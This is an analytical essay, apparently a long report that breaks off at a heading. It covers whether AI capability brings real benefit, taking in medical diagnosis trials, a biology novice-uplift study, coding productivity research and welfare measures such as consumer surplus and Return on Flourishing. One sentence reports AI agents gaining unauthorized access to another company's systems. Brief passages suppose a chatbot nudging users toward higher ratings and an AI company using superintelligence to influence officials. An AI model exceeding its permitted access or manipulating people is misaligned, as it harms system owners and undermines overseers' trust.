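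The ITWeb columnist asks technology companies to show that the benefits of their investments outweigh the full financial, social and environmental costs. That is fair, but companies would then have to count benefits to outsiders as carefully as harms. We have no reason to assume that the uncounted benefits and harms cancel out, or that they fall on the same people. For example, if a claims system pays a doctor sooner but rejects a customer's valid claim, the doctor's gain doesn't compensate the customer.

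## How setting and use change what a capability is worth

Suppose a town council buys a system that drafts decisions on building applications as well as any planning officer could. The office used to decide 20 applications a week, and the system can draft decisions on 200. But residents upload incomplete plans, so many of the drafts are wrong. An inspector must also visit each site, and she can make only 25 visits a week. The council also rewards the office for closing cases quickly, so the staff use the system to find grounds for refusing the difficult ones.

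People often fail to get the information a system could provide, or to act on it. Often another step in the process limits the result, as in the economists' weak-link models, or incentives or rules lead people to use the output for other purposes. A more capable system might prompt residents for the missing drawings, but the inspector would have no more time, and the system would find grounds for refusal even faster.

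### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's impact depends more on its power than on its intelligence. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". A hospital porter with keys to the medicine store has power that a brilliant diagnostic program lacks until someone lets it prescribe. Power doesn't guarantee benefit either, since the porter could use the keys to steal.

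In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes methods, such as language models, from the products companies build with them, and from the later stages in which people adopt those products and adapt to them. He says that testing a model does not show whether the products are useful. He and Kapoor expect the later stages to be slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a system would not remove them by improving itself.

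The main reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest set the pace of adoption. A hospital may take years to approve a prediction tool, but its doctors can open a chatbot today, and the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also argues that AI can transform the world even if only AI companies, governments and armed forces adopt it quickly. It adds that an AI company with a superintelligence could use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

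Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can compare intelligence on a single scale. AI Futures Project answers that size has the same problem. A long thin snake is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than both. This is a fair defence of the word "superintelligence" for extreme cases, but it doesn't show that extreme intelligence would bring extreme power.

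The 76% figure is good evidence that a technology can spread without official approval, but much weaker evidence of impact, because doctors who consult a chatbot may not treat their patients any better. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply, grants that benchmarks do not always measure usefulness and that adoption can be slow where safety matters. It still argues that AI might be more transformative than any earlier technology.

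The two sides mainly disagree about whether a sufficiently capable system could remove the outside limits on it. OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face's systems, so capability can sometimes produce power directly. But breaking into a computer requires no one's cooperation, while medical treatment depends on the patient describing her symptoms and taking the medicine. The argument that a system could remove its limits may therefore apply better to AI's dangers than to its benefits.

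### Diagnosis with and without patients

Suleyman cites Microsoft's results on difficult medical cases when he predicts "medical superintelligence". The results come from a test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, for which Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or an AI system reads a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before naming a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for.

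Microsoft's MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and another who objects to wasteful tests. At its most accurate setting, using OpenAI's o3 model, it diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly. Human doctors averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent cases, and the best reached 41%. The AI systems generally did slightly better on those 56 cases than on the full set, so the doctors did not simply get a harder selection.

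However, they worked under unusual conditions. All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and their median experience was 12 years. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because they could have looked up the published answers. The physicians spent about 12 minutes on each case. In ordinary practice they could have consulted a textbook, asked a colleague or sent the patient to a specialist. The 20% figure therefore measures how often a generalist working alone solves a famously hard case, and is little evidence of how often a hospital would.

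The test also included no healthy patients, so it could not measure false alarms. Suppose 5 of 1,000 people with headaches have a rare disease. A system that detects all five but also wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise about 55 alarms, 50 of them false. It would score perfectly on the rare cases, but the clinic might spend most of its testing budget on people with nothing seriously wrong.

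One case shows how much MAI-DxO relied on accurate answers. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. MAI-DxO's panel asked about this directly, the gatekeeper confirmed it, and the system reached the right diagnosis for $795. Without the panel, o3 ordered a brain scan and other tests, spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. But the gatekeeper always answers accurately from the case file, and a real patient might have denied drinking the sanitiser.

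In the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, the information came from ordinary people acting out written medical scenarios. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used its usual sources of help. People using the models named a relevant condition about 60 percentage points less often than the models did alone. Participants also chose a course of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

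The gap in naming conditions arose mostly in the conversation. The gap in choosing what to do was only about 12 points, and the models themselves were often wrong. Better conversations could have closed much of the first gap, but good advice on when to go to hospital also required better models.

These models date from 2024. Newer ones may have closed much of the gap, but only another trial with real users could establish this. A newer model would presumably also raise MAI-DxO's score, but the score's main limitations would remain because they come from the choice of cases and the truthful gatekeeper. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish that the system works in clinics.

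Sometimes the fault lies with the system rather than its users. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical-records company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It seemed accurate when Epic validated it internally, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alerts. The tool worked worse in the new setting, so training the doctors to use it would have helped little. It belongs to an older generation of prediction software, so its failure is weak evidence of how well language models would do.

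Payment rules can also determine what a hospital gets from a system without changing what the system can do. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 79.9% of cases at a cheaper setting, with an average cost of about $2,400 in tests and consultations, and 85.5% at a setting that cost $7,184. Each additional correct diagnosis therefore costs about $85,000. A hospital paid for each test has a reason to choose the expensive setting for everyone, while an insurer has a reason to insist on the cheaper one even for patients whose lives depend on the diagnosis.

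Kapoor and Narayanan also want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard. For example, two systems might each correctly diagnose 90 of 100 cases, but one always fails on the same ten, all rare skin diseases, while the other fails on a different ten each time. A clinic can send skin patients elsewhere and rely on the first system for everyone else. It would have to check every answer from the second, which may take as long as diagnosing the patients without it.

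### Novices in a laboratory

Models that beat experts on written biology tests may still give a beginner little help in the lab. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* because of concern that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. They gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned each novice to use either only the internet or the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

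Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main endpoint, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, and with only nine successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval ranges from a success rate about one-quarter as high with models as without to one 2.6 times as high.

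Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The group with models also finished about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed each of 21 steps. After seeing the results, they also calculated a combined estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

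The gap between written tests and bench work had more than one cause. One was model error in the cloning task, where the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People also had trouble getting accurate answers to specific questions, although everyone had received four hours of training with language models. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because beginners learn a hand movement more easily by watching it.

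Newer models probably make fewer mistakes with sequences, and they may be better at using photographs of someone's lab bench to guide them. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so we do not know how much of the gap remains. The gap is also partly good news here, because the difficulty that keeps a patient from benefiting from a model's medical knowledge may keep a would-be attacker from using its knowledge of viruses.

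### From code to finished software

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work, and gives programming as an example. AI excels at self-contained coding problems, but its effect on real software engineering is hard to measure and appears modest. Two large studies from 2026 make that effect easier to assess, and at least one found it to be much larger.

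Programmers save a set of related changes as a commit, submit changes for colleagues to check in a pull request, and package the software for users as a release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that carry out a task alone.

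| What they counted | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the steps people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. They estimate that extra code is a very poor substitute for this human work. If two equally important stages combined as their estimate implies, unlimited output from one would raise total output by only about 26%.

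The gap between coding and releases here is not mainly due to weak systems or to users who cannot get answers out of them, and newer tools do not seem to have closed it. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, so releases gained more than a quarter as much as commits. With all three generations of tools, releases grew more than they did with autocomplete alone, but gained only a sixth as much as commits. Agents that could review and launch software reliably might reverse this trend.

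Released software helps nobody until someone uses it. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that the number of new apps had risen moderately, but use of new apps in the first three months after release had not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which could be improving.

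Estimates for programmers as a whole are lower. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. That average includes people who use AI little or not at all, whereas Demirer and colleagues measured the effect on adopters. The two results are compatible, but read separately they give very different impressions of AI's effect.

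### A target that a company reached

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers what followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company met the target in the tenth month, when the measure reached 2.09 times its baseline.

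Little changed when the officer announced the target. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with months of use. Developers had chosen when to start, and the early adopters were already unusually productive, so He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record. Under the strictest adjustment for changes that affected the whole company, the gain was about 1.5 times. He and colleagues consider this strong evidence that AI raised output, but cannot say exactly by how much.

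Pull requests became larger, so people were not splitting work into several pull requests on any large scale, although Goodhart's law would predict that under a target of this kind. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. The downside was in code review. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review soon covered more of them than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The company's chosen measure counted the extra output but not this change in review.

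AI-written code may also need more attention per change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If pull requests double and each needs 11.8% more rounds, reviewers face about 2.2 times as many rounds in total. Reviewers at the company apparently coped by checking less.

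It is unclear how much harm this did. The share of changes that developers later had to undo and the number of fixes after merging both stayed flat, so the automated reviewers may have been good enough. But programmers also learn what their colleagues have built through review, and a loss of shared understanding might not cause trouble for years. He and colleagues also did not measure whether customers got better software, and the GitHub results are a reason not to assume they did.

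In this case, developers' measured gain from AI in the field at least matches the gains in tests. He and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster. If those figures mean time saved, the developers could complete 1.3 to 2.3 times as many such tasks in the same time, and the company's gain of 1.5 to 2.09 times falls within that range. If they mean an increase in tasks completed per hour, the range is only 1.2 to 1.6 times, and the higher estimate for the company exceeds it. The comparison is loose because a pull request is not a standard task, but it is still evidence against the idea that gains always shrink outside the laboratory. One likely reason for the result is that the company's developers had months to learn the tools.

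The company was an unusually good place to try these tools because it paid for commercial ones and didn't limit their use, so He and colleagues treat its gain as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. They mention a field study in which experienced open-source developers became 19% slower with AI. That study used older tools, but we can't tell how much of the company's success came from better models, because He and colleagues could not separate the effects of the three model generations released during their own study. But the age of the code mattered a great deal. Developers with the same tools gained most in projects started since 2022 and hardly anything in the old ones.

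## Measures of human welfare applied to AI

A company can double the number of pull requests it merges without making anyone's life better. A benefit criterion therefore requires a measure of welfare, and different measures can give different results for the same change. Suppose a family stops paying a tutor $2,000 a year because a free chatbot now helps their daughter with her homework. Whether this counts as a gain depends partly on which measure we use, such as national output, the value the family places on the change, the parents' satisfaction or the daughter's relationships.

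### Output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Statisticians estimate it from business surveys, tax records and other data on sales and incomes. GDP includes the $2,000 that a family pays a tutor but not the help their daughter gets from a free chatbot. Switching from the tutor to the chatbot therefore lowers GDP unless the family spends the money on something else, even if their daughter learns just as much.

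In *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, Nguyen points out that GDP also omits volunteering and unpaid care, and that an accident can raise GDP because people spend money on repairs. If two parents each paid the other $20,000 to look after their children, GDP would rise by $40,000, though the children would probably be no better off.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, adds that GDP does not show who receives the gains. GDP could still rise if AI made a few owners much richer while most wages fell. Ruan would keep GDP for purposes it serves well, such as showing how much a government can tax, and publish accounts of flourishing, distribution and risk alongside it.

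### Consumer surplus

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most someone would pay for a good and its price. A person who would pay $30 for a month of a chatbot that costs $20 gains $10, or $30 if the chatbot is free. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson propose adding such gains to national accounts in a measure they call GDP-B, with B for benefits. In slides on the method, Collis calculates that counting Facebook alone would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth between 2004 and 2017.

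A first estimate put the consumer surplus from generative AI at about $97 billion for the United States in 2024, against revenue of roughly $7 billion. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the estimate from the Wall Street Journal. It was calculated by multiplying an average value of $98 a month by 82 million users and 12 months. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) puts the result at about 0.33% of GDP, though the comparison is loose because GDP measures spending and leaves out the surplus people get from everything else they buy.

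Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, explain the method. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a sum of money. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

$$\Pr(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta \ln p)}}$$

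Here $p$ is the offer, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the numbers that make the curve fit best. The median value is $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$, the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area, from $0 to $500, under the curve that shows what share of users would refuse each offer.

A small example shows why this area gives the mean. Suppose the lowest offers three users would accept are $5, $10 and $300. Everyone refuses offers below $5, two-thirds refuse offers between $5 and $10, and one-third refuse offers between $10 and $300. The area is 5 × 1 + 5 × 2/3 + 290 × 1/3 = 105, which is also the mean of the three amounts, while the median is $10.

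The real answers were similarly lopsided, with a mean of $124.50 a month and a median of about $11. Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. The median also rose, from either $3.39 or $2.27 in 2025 (the paper gives both figures). Nguyen puts the total for July 2026 at $183 billion. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the latest growth came from new users.

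About 12% of people refused even $500, and because the calculation caps each valuation at $500, they account for roughly $60 of the $124.50 average. If they would all have refused $1,000 as well, a cap of $1,000 would add another $60 per user, or $83 billion a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their cap conservative. However, the AI survey was hypothetical, so people could easily refuse $500 without giving up any real money. In slides about earlier experiments, Brynjolfsson (2025) describes a design in which participants risk losing the service if they accept an offer, which gives them a reason to answer carefully.

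The survey also asked about giving up every AI tool at once. Someone who lost only one chatbot could switch to another and might want very little compensation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The $172 billion is therefore an estimate for all AI tools together, and we cannot use it to rank models or to tell how much value a more capable one adds.

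A demand for compensation also doesn't always indicate a benefit. A heavy smoker might want more than $500 to go a month without cigarettes. People may also want to keep a tool only because others have it. Suppose each of 30 students would want $100 a month to stop using a chatbot for essays while her classmates carried on. Their answers would add up to a surplus of $3,000 a month, even if all of them would prefer that nobody used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not a full welfare analysis, because it leaves out addiction, lost expertise and other effects on society.

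### Reported life satisfaction

Researchers can measure welfare without using money by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Some economists convert the answers into WELLBYs, or well-being-adjusted life years. One WELLBY is a one-point rise in one person's satisfaction that lasts a year. The British Treasury's 2021 guidance suggests valuing a WELLBY at about £13,000 in 2019 prices, so that officials can compare projects such as a park and a bus route. If a homework chatbot raised the satisfaction of 10,000 parents by 0.1 points for a year, it would produce 1,000 WELLBYs, worth about £13 million.

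A gain that small is hard to detect. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, researchers would need about 6,300 parents with the chatbot and 6,300 without it to have an 80% chance of finding the effect. Most trials of a single product are far smaller, so they could easily miss a benefit worth millions.

Sen worried that someone who has been poor and badly treated for years may learn to be content with little, and that her high satisfaction score would then hide her deprivation. Ruan and colleagues object that a single score reveals little about particular parts of a life. A man whose finances improve while his friendships weaken might give the same answer, 7, before and after.

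### Substantive freedoms

Sen would measure people's substantive freedoms as well as what they achieve. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, explain the idea by comparing someone who is fasting with someone who is starving, since neither eats but the person fasting could. A survey of chatbot use would likewise group a man who prefers to write his own letters with a man who has no internet connection, although only the second lacks the freedom to use a chatbot.

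Whether a tool gives someone a new freedom depends on what Sen's followers call conversion factors, the personal, social and environmental conditions that let people turn a resource into something they value. A bicycle expands what people can do far more in the Netherlands, which has good cycle paths, than in a desert. A homework chatbot helps a girl only if she can read its explanations, her parents let her study and the connection works. AI can also narrow people's freedoms, for example when a lending program denies someone a mortgage.

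Researchers cannot observe people's options directly, so they have to infer them from answers to questions about what people could do and from data on incomes, laws and services. They must also decide which options matter, because, as Ratti and Graves note, the freedom to become a hitman does not help anyone flourish. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central freedoms and wants governments to secure a minimum level of each, but it is unclear what that minimum should be. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which draws on Sen's ideas, relies on life expectancy, schooling and national income. These mostly record what people have achieved, which is easier to find out than what they could have done.

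### Flourishing domains and a benchmark

Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, measures flourishing in six domains: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character, close relationships, and financial security. He chose the first five because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake, and included financial security because it helps people keep the other five. His method relies on self-reports, which the Global Flourishing Study is collecting from about 200,000 participants in 22 countries.

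Six separate scores give more information than a single overall score. If the daughter's grades and confidence improve but she misses her tutor, the loss can appear under relationships. But self-reports are less reliable in some domains than in others. For example, a modest person may well give herself a lower score for character than a braggart gives himself.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) turns a version of this list into a test for language models, the Flourishing AI Benchmark. Some of its 1,229 questions have a correct answer, including questions from professional licensing exams, while others describe a realistic situation and ask for advice. Language models instructed to act as experts grade the advice. For example, they assess how an answer about debt bears on character and meaning as well as on finances. The final score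 is a geometric mean across the dimensions, which penalises uneven performance. The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100.

The benchmark scores a model's answers but does not measure how they affect people's lives. A chatbot could earn full marks for its advice about sleep even if a user stays up late talking to it. Hilliard and colleagues cite research in which language models agreed with human judges more often than the humans agreed with one another. This supports using models to judge which answer people would prefer, but people can prefer an answer that does them no good. In a trial by Bean and colleagues, people using capable models did no better than the control group, which is a reason not to assume that a model helps people because it gives good answers.

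Hilliard and colleagues also exclude job losses, energy use and whether a model refers people to a human expert when it should. A model could therefore score highly and still do harm overall. The benchmark is more useful for finding bad advice, such as telling someone in debt to gamble.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark also has a seventh dimension, faith and spirituality. VanderWeele had treated religious community as a route to flourishing, like family or work, and not as a component of it. In *New Flourishing AI Benchmark Measures Performance of Top LLMs Across Key Dimensions* (2025), Gloo, the company behind the benchmark, describes itself as a technology platform serving "the faith ecosystem".

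A later version, described on Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* page, grades models from an explicitly Christian worldview. None of the 36 models tested in June 2026 scored above 78, and they averaged 50 on faith, partly because they tended to give neutral or secular answers. A Hindu or an atheist might want such answers. Gloo is open about its criteria, but a reader who saw only the word "flourishing" could mistake a low score for evidence that a model makes lives worse.

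### Return on Flourishing

Ruan and colleagues want to measure AI's effects on people and relate them to cost. They use six dimensions of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. Spiritual well-being includes meaning, hope and moral orientation, with or without religion. Planetary well-being concerns ecosystems' ability to sustain life.

They think surveys alone are too slow and expensive for companies adopting AI quickly, so they add records organisations already keep. A measure of physical well-being might combine self-rated sleep with sickness absence, and one of relational well-being might combine loneliness with volunteering. They warn that some records are ambiguous, since sickness absence can rise because conditions have worsened or because people can finally take time off. Divorce rates, which they also suggest, are ambiguous too, since a fall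 could mean happier marriages or fewer people able to leave bad ones.

Planetary well-being does not fit easily into a measure of one person's welfare. The loss of a forest may seriously harm wildlife or future generations without making life worse for a person who has never heard of it. Including planetary well-being ensures that this damage is counted, but the total then no longer measures human welfare alone.

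The paper combines the six dimensions in a weighted sum:

$$F = \sum_{j=1}^{6} w_j D_j$$

Here $D_1$ to $D_6$ are the scores in the six dimensions, and the weights $w_1$ to $w_6$, which add up to 1, represent society's priorities. Return on Flourishing (RoF) is the change in $F$ divided by the resources invested, $C$:

$$RoF = \frac{F_{t+1} - F_t}{C_t}$$

Suppose workers score 60 before their employer introduces an AI system and 63 a year later. If the system cost $1 million, RoF is 3 points per million dollars. But if similar workers elsewhere also started at 60 and reached 64 without the system, the system apparently left its users a point worse off, and RoF should be −1. The formula can also understate the benefit. If users fell from 60 to 58 while the comparison group fell from 60 to 55, RoF would be negative even though the system apparently left its users 3 points better off.

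Ruan and colleagues describe RoF in words as counterfactual, and they want trials in which some people do not use AI at all. But the printed formula subtracts the flourishing people had before the system, which lets a company take credit for anything else that went well that year. Subtracting the flourishing people would have had without the system would fix this.

Dividing by cost creates a different problem. A leaflet that costs $1,000 and adds 10 points of flourishing across its readers would rank above a national programme that costs $200 million and adds 1 million points, because the leaflet produces 10 points per $1,000 and the programme only 5. Yet the programme does 100,000 times as much good. The ratio would be the right guide if an organisation could repeat the leaflet 200,000 times with the same success. Usually it would soon run out of people who needed the leaflet, and it should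 then compare how much good it could do by spending its whole budget in different ways.

The ratio also misranks harmful projects, because a project that spends more to do the same harm gets a higher score. One that does 10 points of harm for $1,000 has a return of −10 per $1,000, while one that does the same harm for $10,000 has a return of −1 per $1,000.

Finally, in a weighted sum, a gain in one dimension can hide a loss in another. The table compares three sets of equally weighted scores.

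| Scores in the six dimensions | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 75 in all six | 75 | 75 |
| 90 in five, 10 in one | 76.7 | 62.4 |
| 100 in five, 20 in one | 86.7 | 76.5 |

Someone who scores 10 for relationships may have nobody to call in an emergency, yet her average is higher than that of someone who does fairly well in everything. The geometric mean, which Hilliard and colleagues use, reverses this ranking. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because it still ranks a person with five scores of 100 and one of 20 slightly above a person with six scores of 75.

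Ruan and colleagues add five conditions that an AI project should ordinarily meet before anyone approves or expands it:

- Its counterfactual RoF is positive.
- No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
- No substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds up under different weights, measures, time periods and assumptions about causes.
- The project does at least as well as feasible alternatives.

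These conditions answer much of the criticism. They require a counterfactual, and a threshold of 30 would rule out both of the lopsided profiles in the table. But relational well-being could fall from 90 to 31 without crossing that threshold. Stakeholders might call that loss unacceptable, though the paper leaves them to define "unacceptable".

The conditions also make the ratio less important. The first condition depends only on whether flourishing rises compared with what would have happened otherwise, because a gain divided by a positive cost is still positive. A project that cost $10 billion and added a single point would meet it. Only the comparison with alternatives could then rule the project out, and Ruan and colleagues do not specify whether to compare ratios or total gains.

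The paper illustrates its approach with an imaginary company that introduces AI across 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, security and meaning. An ordinary business case would count this as a success, whereas the paper's rules would require the company to redesign the work, perhaps by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains. This is a sensible use of the framework, but no company has tested it in a field trial, and the paper acknowledges that the weights have not been calibrated.

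The paper also proposes including flourishing in an AI system's own objective, $R = \alpha\Pi + \beta F$, where $\Pi$ is profit or some other output and $F$ is flourishing. It concludes that flourishing increasingly dominates as production becomes abundant, because $\beta$ approaches 1. This follows only if $\alpha$ becomes small. If $\alpha$ stayed at 5 while $\beta$ reached 1, a point of profit would still count five times as much as a point of flourishing measured on the same scale. The equation also omits the conditions above, although the paper warns against using RoF as a ready-made reward function.

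### Seven commitments

Ruan wrote *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* as a companion to the work on RoF. It defines value by seven commitments and avoids equations because Ruan thinks people should settle the moral choices before turning them into a formula. The table compares the commitments with RoF.

| Commitment | What it requires | Is it in the RoF formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Comparison with a credible baseline | No, but the conditions require it |
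| Multidimensional | Several kinds of well-being | Yes, although the formula adds them together |
| Capability-based | Attention to people's substantive freedoms | No |
| Agency-preserving | Informed choice, freedom from manipulation, and the ability to leave or change one's aims | No |
| Distribution-sensitive | Attention to who gains and who loses | Only through weights on people, which the paper gives separately |
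| Dynamic and regenerative | Benefits that last and help produce later ones | No, it covers a single period |
| Constrained | Limits that no gain can override | No, but the conditions set some |

The commitment to agency adds the most. A companion chatbot might raise a lonely man's emotional score while making it painful for him to leave, and RoF could record only the gain. Ruan would treat losing a real option to leave as a loss of value in itself. Ruan also argues that once an AI system can shape what people want, their use of it is poor evidence that it benefits them, which is another reason for caution about consumer surplus.

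Ruan's main output is a profile that reports each dimension and affected group separately, and any overall score is secondary. The profile describes a system together with its surroundings. In one example, two firms use identical AI to halve the hours needed for each unit of output. One quickly dismisses staff and monitors the rest, while the other shortens the working week and shares the profits. The firms rank similarly on conventional measures of productivity and profit, but their workers fare very differently. The example assumes these results, so it shows what a profile could reveal but is not evidence about real firms.

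The limits need more careful wording. Ruan calls an AI project net-positive only if it breaches no floor for basic flourishing, agency or the planet, among others, but also cites evidence that humanity has already crossed several planetary boundaries. On a strict reading, a system that cuts a country's emissions by 1% might fail because the boundaries would remain crossed. Elsewhere, Ruan rules out projects that push people below a floor. That wording would allow this system, but it might also allow a project that harms people who are already below the floor. A better rule would forbid making anyone below a floor worse off.

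### Objections to measuring welfare

Even a good comparison group may not reveal a system's effect on society. Suppose 100 people apply for 50 jobs, and half of them use AI to write their applications. Thirty of the users get jobs, compared with 20 of the others. Researchers running this as a trial would estimate that AI raises an applicant's chance from 40% to 60%, but AI created no jobs and only changed who got them. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing whole towns or industries, but they may not find a town without AI once nearly everyone uses it.

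Companies may also game the measures. Ruan accepts that this will happen if people treat flourishing metrics as targets without safeguards. An employer could raise average satisfaction by dismissing its unhappiest staff before the survey, and a chatbot could encourage its users to give higher ratings. Ruan recommends independent audits, interviews and periodically changing the indicators. Audits would probably catch the dismissals. Changing the indicators makes cheating harder, but also makes it harder to tell whether people are better off than they were five years ago.

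Some people will object that researchers are being paternalistic when they decide what a good life contains. Ruan replies that relying on people's preferences is not neutral either, because it favours those with more money and accepts wants that advertising or poverty has shaped. This is a good defence of measuring several things and publishing the results, but it is weaker when a system acts on the measure. Recording that a woman sees few friends does not restrict her, but a chatbot that kept steering her towards company because its objective rewarded relational well-being would interfere with a life she may have chosen.

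People who disagree about what is good may still agree about a particular choice. Suppose users of system A end up with scores of 80 for health and 40 for relationships, while users of system B end up with 60 and 70. A has the higher weighted sum only if health gets more than 60% of the weight, so people who all give it less can agree on B without agreeing on the exact weight. If others give health 70%, they will favor A, and Ruan would leave that disagreement visible instead of hiding it in an average. This seems right, though a government with money for only one system still has to choose.

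Someone has to decide whose weights a flourishing index uses. Ruan argues that developers should not set them alone, but recognises that governments, experts and majorities can also set them to serve their own interests. Public consultation, protection for minorities and a right of appeal would help. Every measure that adds people's gains together contains weights, so leaving out explicit ones does not solve the problem. GDP weights things by market price, and consumer surplus gives more weight to people who would demand more money to give up a product. The weights in a flourishing index are at least easier to see and dispute.

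Another objection is that measures of human welfare leave out the suffering of individual animals, even when, like planetary well-being, they cover biodiversity and the survival of species. An AI system that let farms keep twice as many chickens in the same space could make billions of birds miserable without endangering the species. GDP and consumer surplus could still rise because eggs would be cheaper.

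Ruan and colleagues count the flourishing of future people, who cannot answer surveys or demand compensation, so someone else has to estimate it. They multiply each person's flourishing by a weight and add the results to get $F$, but they don't specify whether the weights on people must sum to 1. If everyone has a weight of 1, $F$ is a total, which rises whenever someone with a positive score is born. If the weights are equal and sum to 1, $F$ is an average, which can rise when someone dies. For example, three people with scores of 80, 80 and 20 have an average of 60. If the person with 20 dies, the average rises to 80, although nobody has benefited.

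AI systems might eventually have welfare of their own. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 20% chance that someone would create one by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds likely or important, so the figures may be too high.

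If the experts are roughly right, the omission could soon become serious. Their median estimate was that, if the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, digital minds could collectively have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of its arrival. The experts disagreed about whether those minds' lives would be good or bad overall. Ruan does not count present systems, because acting strategically is not enough to show that something can feel, but would revise the theory given credible evidence of sentience.

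## What studies have found about AI use and well-being

Ruan and colleagues found few studies of mental health or relationships that compared people who use AI with similar people who don't. A trial that gives everyone a chatbot and varies only how the chatbot behaves can show which version is better, but not whether either is better than having no chatbot.

### Two weeks without AI

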